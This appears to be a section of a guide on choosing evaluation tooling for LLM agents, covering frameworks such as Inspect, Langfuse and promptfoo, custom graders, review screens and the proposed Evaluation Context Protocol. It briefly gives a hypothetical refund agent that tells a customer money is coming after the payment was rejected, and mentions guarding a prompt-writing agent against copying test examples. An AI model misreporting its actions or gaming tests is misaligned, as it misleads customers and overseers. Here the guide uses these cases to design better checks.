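| Running tasks | Containers, parallel runs, limits, retries | The database snapshot, the fixed clock, the simulated payment service |
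| Storing and viewing traces | Collection, search, a viewer | Masking of personal data, a copy of the final database state |
| Generic graders | Text matching, tool-call comparison, scores for qualities such as factuality | Tests of those scores against human labels |
| Product-specific graders | A place to plug them in | The refund check, the required steps, the rubric for replies |
| Review screens | A queue of runs with fields for labels and comments | A page showing the order, the policy and the conversation together |

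Running containers and storing traces works much the same way for a refund agent as for a flight-booking agent, so the shop gains little by writing that software itself. Anthropic advises picking a framework quickly and putting the effort into tasks and graders, since a framework is only as good as the tasks it runs. Many teams combine several tools or start with a few scripts.

### What the tools do

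Inspect and Harbor run agents on test tasks. Inspect Scout and Transluce's Docent help people search finished runs. LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and Braintrust collect traces from tests and live use, and let a team attach grades to them. promptfoo runs tests from the command line and also looks for security weaknesses.

Some of the drawbacks in the next table come from a comparison of platforms in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026).

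| Tool | Main strength | License and hosting | Worth knowing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Detailed, documented evaluation logs | Open source, on the team's own machines | Made for test suites, not for monitoring live traffic |
| Harbor | Many container runs at once, with established benchmarks ready to use | Runs across cloud providers | Its trajectory files contain no final state or grades |
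| LangSmith | Little setup for agents built with LangChain | Commercial | More work to connect to other agent code |
| Langfuse | Similar functions to LangSmith | Core under the MIT license, self-hosted or in Langfuse's cloud | Some security features need a commercial license |
| Phoenix | Tracing built on OpenTelemetry | Open source, run by the team | Arize sells a managed version, AX |
| Braintrust | Fast search through very large traces | Commercial, with a free tier | The free tier stores only 1 GB |
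| promptfoo | Tests from the command line | Open-source command-line tool | OpenAI plans to build it into its own platform |

Arize AI's *Arize AX or Arize Phoenix* suggests choosing between the company's two products based on who will operate the platform and what has to run continuously. The same considerations apply to Langfuse, because even with a free license, someone has to spend time on upgrades and backups.

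Exporting the data can be harder than importing it. hamel.dev, whose author works with several of these platforms, reports that downloading traces in bulk often requires extra code, because the vendor's interface returns them a page at a time or stops responding. Before committing to a tool, the shop should test it by loading 1,000 runs, downloading them all with full tool results, and writing a label back to each one.

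hamel.dev finds the main platforms very similar and gives more weight to the quality of a vendor's support. It also warns that a detailed comparison of features would be out of date within a week, so the shop should check the current documentation for anything it depends on.

Frameworks can also change owners. ClickHouse, the company behind the database that Langfuse uses, bought Langfuse in January 2026. Langfuse (2026) promised no immediate changes for users, and ClickHouse said the core would keep its MIT license. In March, OpenAI announced that it was buying promptfoo and would add its technology to Frontier, a platform for building and running agents in companies. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used promptfoo's tools, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026).

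Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, agreed in August to buy Arize in a deal valued at $915 million (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). It had completed the purchase by October 2 (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). LangChain raised $300 million in November (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*).

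A new owner can change prices and priorities, though none of these deals means that a product will disappear. An open-source license gives only partial protection. The shop could keep running its copy of Langfuse whatever ClickHouse decided, but it might have to fix that copy itself.

### What teams do

Monitoring is much more common than testing. In LangChain's survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 89% had some form of observability, meaning software that shows what their agents are doing. By comparison, 52.4% ran offline tests on a prepared set of tasks, and 37.3% evaluated live runs. Among organizations with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation.

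LangChain sells LangSmith, which does both monitoring and testing, so people who answer its survey may be more interested in such tools than most. The gap between monitoring and testing is still plausible, because a team can install tracing software in an afternoon but has to write its own test tasks.

Pan and colleagues also found little formal testing. Human review was the most common evaluation method in their survey. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, which the researchers define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own benchmarks, four from existing material such as logs and support tickets and one from scratch with expert labels.

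The researchers found many of the 20 teams through their own contacts, so 75% is only a rough guide to the industry. The interviews are more useful for explaining why benchmarks are rare, and they describe two problems that a framework wouldn't have removed. Two teams in regulated fields had no public data and spent months collecting and labeling their own. Another team had different tools and dialogue for every client, so one standard test wouldn't have fit every client.

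Although 61% of the wider survey used an agent framework, 17 of these 20 teams wrote their own agent code too. Some needed to connect to in-house systems, some found the basic loop easy to write, and some had security policies that banned certain outside libraries. These reasons concern agent scaffolds rather than evaluation harnesses, but a ban on outside libraries could affect both.

### Scores that nobody can act on

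A team can buy a tool that produces scores and still struggle to use them. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

One of them worked on a product whose team scored it for "groundedness", or how well its answers were supported by the customer's documents. The team chose this measure partly because it was the one people "were rejecting the least". When the participant asked what the developers would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

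A low score like this could come from the prompt, the model, the document search or a combination of them, so it doesn't identify the part that needs fixing. Another participant described having to develop a separate set of tests to find out which of six components was responsible.

The main weakness of generic graders is their poor fit to a specific product. hamel.dev argues that scores for "helpfulness" or "hallucination" rarely capture the failures that matter to a product, such as a leasing assistant that offers an apartment viewing at an unavailable time. It accepts using them only to sort runs and find some worth reading. For the shop, a fall in helpfulness from 4.2 to 3.9 could have almost any cause, whereas a count of missing eligibility checks would direct the team to the part of the prompt that requires them.

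van der Maden and colleagues suggest three habits that need no new software:

1. For each component, write down its most likely failure, how the team would notice it, and what the team could change in response.
2. Keep a shared record of observations and fixes, and ask experts to explain why an output is wrong instead of just marking it wrong.
3. Change one thing at a time, then record its effect and whether the team kept it.

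These habits come from the more successful teams in the interviews and from related research, and the study didn't test whether they work elsewhere. The third habit is difficult with a small suite, because many single changes have effects too small to detect in the total score. The shop should look first at the check the change was meant to affect. For example, if it rewrites the eligibility instruction, it should count missing eligibility checks before and after.

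The interviews also show why some teams build their own tools. One participant found many frameworks but no evidence of which worked for real products, and thought that learning a new platform often wasn't worth the effort, so the team built its own. The researchers warn that quick local solutions, such as manual spreadsheets, become hard to maintain as the work grows. Even if a shared framework's ready-made scores don't help, there is good reason to use it for retries and log viewing, because the team then doesn't have to repair its own code for them.

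### The cost of a custom grader

The Universal Verifier, Microsoft Research's grader for web agents, shows how much work an ambitious grader can take to build. It contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, and one expert ran 32 experiments over three weeks to develop it.

Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's job. They blanked out all 2,000 lines of prompts and had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, write new ones. The agent ran the verifier on the 140 labeled runs, measured the verifier's agreement with people, and tried again. Each change had to raise kappa without raising the false pass rate, or the system automatically undid it. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

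The agent finished in about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. Its kappa leveled off at around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. The researchers describe this as roughly 70% of the expert's quality, although the ratio of these rounded kappas is closer to 80%. The agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the larger design changes that had helped the expert most.

The agent had a considerable head start because it kept the expert's 3,000 lines of code and received the expert's design principles, such as scoring process and outcome separately. The comparison therefore shows how quickly an agent can write prompts for a known design, not how quickly it can invent one. The agent also needed the human labels to measure its progress.

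When the agent started from the expert's best prompts instead, it improved on them. Rosset and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding the main design and agents at fine-tuning it. But they measured the improvement on the same 140 runs that the agent used to choose its changes, so some of it may not carry over to new runs.

The shop can divide the work in the same way. Someone who knows the refund policy writes the criteria and labels the runs. A coding agent then adjusts the grader's prompt under a similar rule, without access to the runs held back for the final test.

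Most product teams need a much smaller grader. The shop, for example, can check a refund with a few dozen lines of code. Broader systems take longer to build. According to Anthropic, the team behind the coding agent Bolt spent three months building one that runs the agent, analyzes its code, tests the resulting apps in a browser and uses model graders to check whether the agent followed instructions.

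For a model grader, labeling examples can take longer than writing the code. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labeled examples for each type of failure, plus weekly maintenance. At five minutes each, 100 examples take a little over eight hours. Labeling for four graders could therefore take most of a working week before anyone writes a prompt, unless some examples serve more than one grader. This is a good reason to start with a grader for truthfulness and add one for tone later.

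### Review screens

hamel.dev considers a custom review screen the best investment a team can make in evaluation. A coding assistant can help build one in hours, and it can show information that a general trace viewer leaves in separate systems. The shop's screen could put the customer's messages beside the order, the delivery date and the relevant policy rule, with the raw tool calls hidden until the reviewer wants them.

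The guide estimates that teams with their own screens improve their products about ten times faster. This is the author's impression from consulting work, not a measurement, and teams that build such screens may already be more committed to reading runs. But even a much smaller gain would justify a few hours of work.

A ready-made review screen may be better when dozens of reviewers work in different places and each is allowed to see only certain data, because building those access controls takes much longer than building the screen.

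### Keeping the work portable

Wattamwar and colleagues argue that evaluations are too closely tied to particular agent frameworks and hosted platforms. A check written for a LangChain agent on one platform may not work for a CrewAI agent on another. A team that switches frameworks or platforms could lose its traces, human labels, prompts and any grader that depends on the vendor's code.

The shop can avoid most of this by keeping its graders independent of the framework. The refund grader needs only the task, the database before and after the run, and the tool calls. A small adapter can extract these from each tool's files:

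```
record = read_inspect_log(file)      # now
record = read_harbor_run(folder)     # after a move to Harbor

result = grade(record.task, record.before,
               record.after, record.calls)
```

If the shop changes frameworks, it writes a new adapter and keeps the grader. The Harbor adapter would have to get the database states from the shop's own storage, because the trajectory file doesn't contain them.

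Prompts and rubrics can go in Git with the rest of the code, which is the approach preferred on hamel.dev. Vendors offer prompt editors that are easier for nontechnical staff to use, but these often can't run the product's own tools, so a prompt that works in the editor may behave differently in the real agent.

To check whether it could leave the vendor, the shop can export 100 runs every few months and grade them on a computer with no connection to the vendor. The code graders should return the same 100 verdicts as before. If they don't, the export is missing something.

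#### The Evaluation Context Protocol

Wattamwar and colleagues propose a shared interface, the Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP), so that one set of checks can work with agents built in different frameworks. It uses JSON-RPC, a standard way for one program to call a function in another. An evaluation has three kinds of call:

1. `agent/initialize` starts the agent and returns its name and capabilities.
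2. `agent/step` sends the agent one turn and returns the result.
3. `agent/reset` clears the agent's temporary state before the next scenario.

Each result contains the public reply, the tool calls and an "evaluation context", an explanation of the agent's decisions that is safe to share with an evaluator. A team lists its checks in a file and runs them with one command. If any check fails, the run fails, so the team can use the command to block a software release.

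The researchers wrote adapters for LangChain, LlamaIndex, CrewAI and PydanticAI. Each runs the existing agent and translates its output, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. This is some evidence that the interface is practical, but all the adapters come from the same project.

The current version wouldn't be enough for the refund agent. Each tool call includes the tool's name and arguments but not its result. Suppose the agent asks for a $64 refund, the payment service rejects the request, and the agent tells the customer the money is on its way. The reply and the tool call would both look correct. An optional log field could contain the error, but ECP doesn't yet have a grader for that field. The shop would still need to query its database and restore it between runs.

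The evaluation context also needs checking, because it comes from the agent's side and doesn't prove what happened. Several of the adapters currently create it just by joining together the captured reasoning text.

Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that the project is at an early stage. They have no evidence yet that ECP catches more faults than checking outcomes alone, that independent versions work together, or that it works at scale outside their own tests. The shop can use a small interface between agent and grader without depending on ECP.

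### Two choices

Suppose the refund agent belongs to a start-up with two engineers and one person who answers customers, and a bank has an agent that handles disputed card payments. Both need all five layers, but they would reasonably choose differently.

| Layer | Three-person start-up | Regulated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Running tasks | Inspect, with a small simulated shop | Inspect or Harbor inside the bank's network, after a security review |
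| Traces | A hosted service | Self-hosted Langfuse with a commercial license, or Phoenix |
| Generic graders | None, except to find runs to read | The same, and never as a target for teams |
| Product-specific graders | Code for refunds, one model grader for truthfulness | Written by each product team and checked by dispute staff |
| Review screen | A notebook, then a simple custom page | A ready-made tool with access controls, or a page in the existing case system |

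#### The start-up

The start-up's scarcest resource is time, so it shouldn't build a task runner or a trace database. It can begin with the minimum hamel.dev recommends, which is for the person who knows the customers to spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. The engineers then write code checks for the failures that person finds. They add a model grader only for false promises, which code can't reliably catch.

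A hosted service saves the engineers from maintaining a server, but they should estimate how much data they will store. The sample refund run used about 14,500 input tokens across its model calls. At roughly four bytes per token, saving every request in full takes about 58 KB per run. With 200 customers a day, that would fill Braintrust's 1 GB free tier in about three months. If the service stored repeated messages only once, the free tier would last about 11 months.

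The start-up can accept some lock-in on traces, since losing old ones would only be a nuisance. It should keep its tasks, labels, prompts and graders in its own repository, because those took the most work and would be hardest to replace. Paying for a better platform won't help if nobody has time to read the runs.

#### The bank

The bank may not be allowed to send customers' payment records to a hosted service, so it needs tools it can run itself. Langfuse is a strong candidate, but a regulated bank will probably need features that the free version lacks. Langfuse's *How did we get here?* explains that most product features have been under the MIT license since June 2025, while audit logs, data retention policies and automatic management of user accounts remain commercial. The bank should compare the price of the commercial license with the cost of building those features itself, including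 the cost of proving to an auditor that they work. According to Wattamwar and colleagues, Braintrust has little documentation for systems that are completely cut off from the internet, which would be a problem if the bank runs its tools on such a system.

The bank also has to let people read real cases without exposing those cases to everyone who works on the agent. hamel.dev recommends using real data that the team has permission to inspect, such as conversations from customers who agreed to share them. The next best option is to have experts who already have access do the checking. The bank's dispute staff could confirm or correct the agent's reasoning as part of their normal work, and those corrections could become labels. Edited records come third, as long as the edits preserve the behavior under test, and synthetic cases are the last resort.

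The bank has several teams building agents, and hamel.dev recommends standardizing how teams sample runs, record failures and compare graders with people, rather than giving them all the same dashboard and quality score. Anthropic found a similar division effective, with a dedicated team running the infrastructure while product teams and experts write most of the tasks. The bank can start with the disputes team and add shared features only when a second team needs them.

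The bank should ask every supplier what happens if the company is sold, and put the right to a full export in the contract. It should also consider who owns the testing tool. If its agent uses an OpenAI model, promptfoo would come from the same company as the model under test. Shared ownership doesn't make the results wrong, but the bank could keep its most important checks in its own code, where an auditor can read and rerun them.
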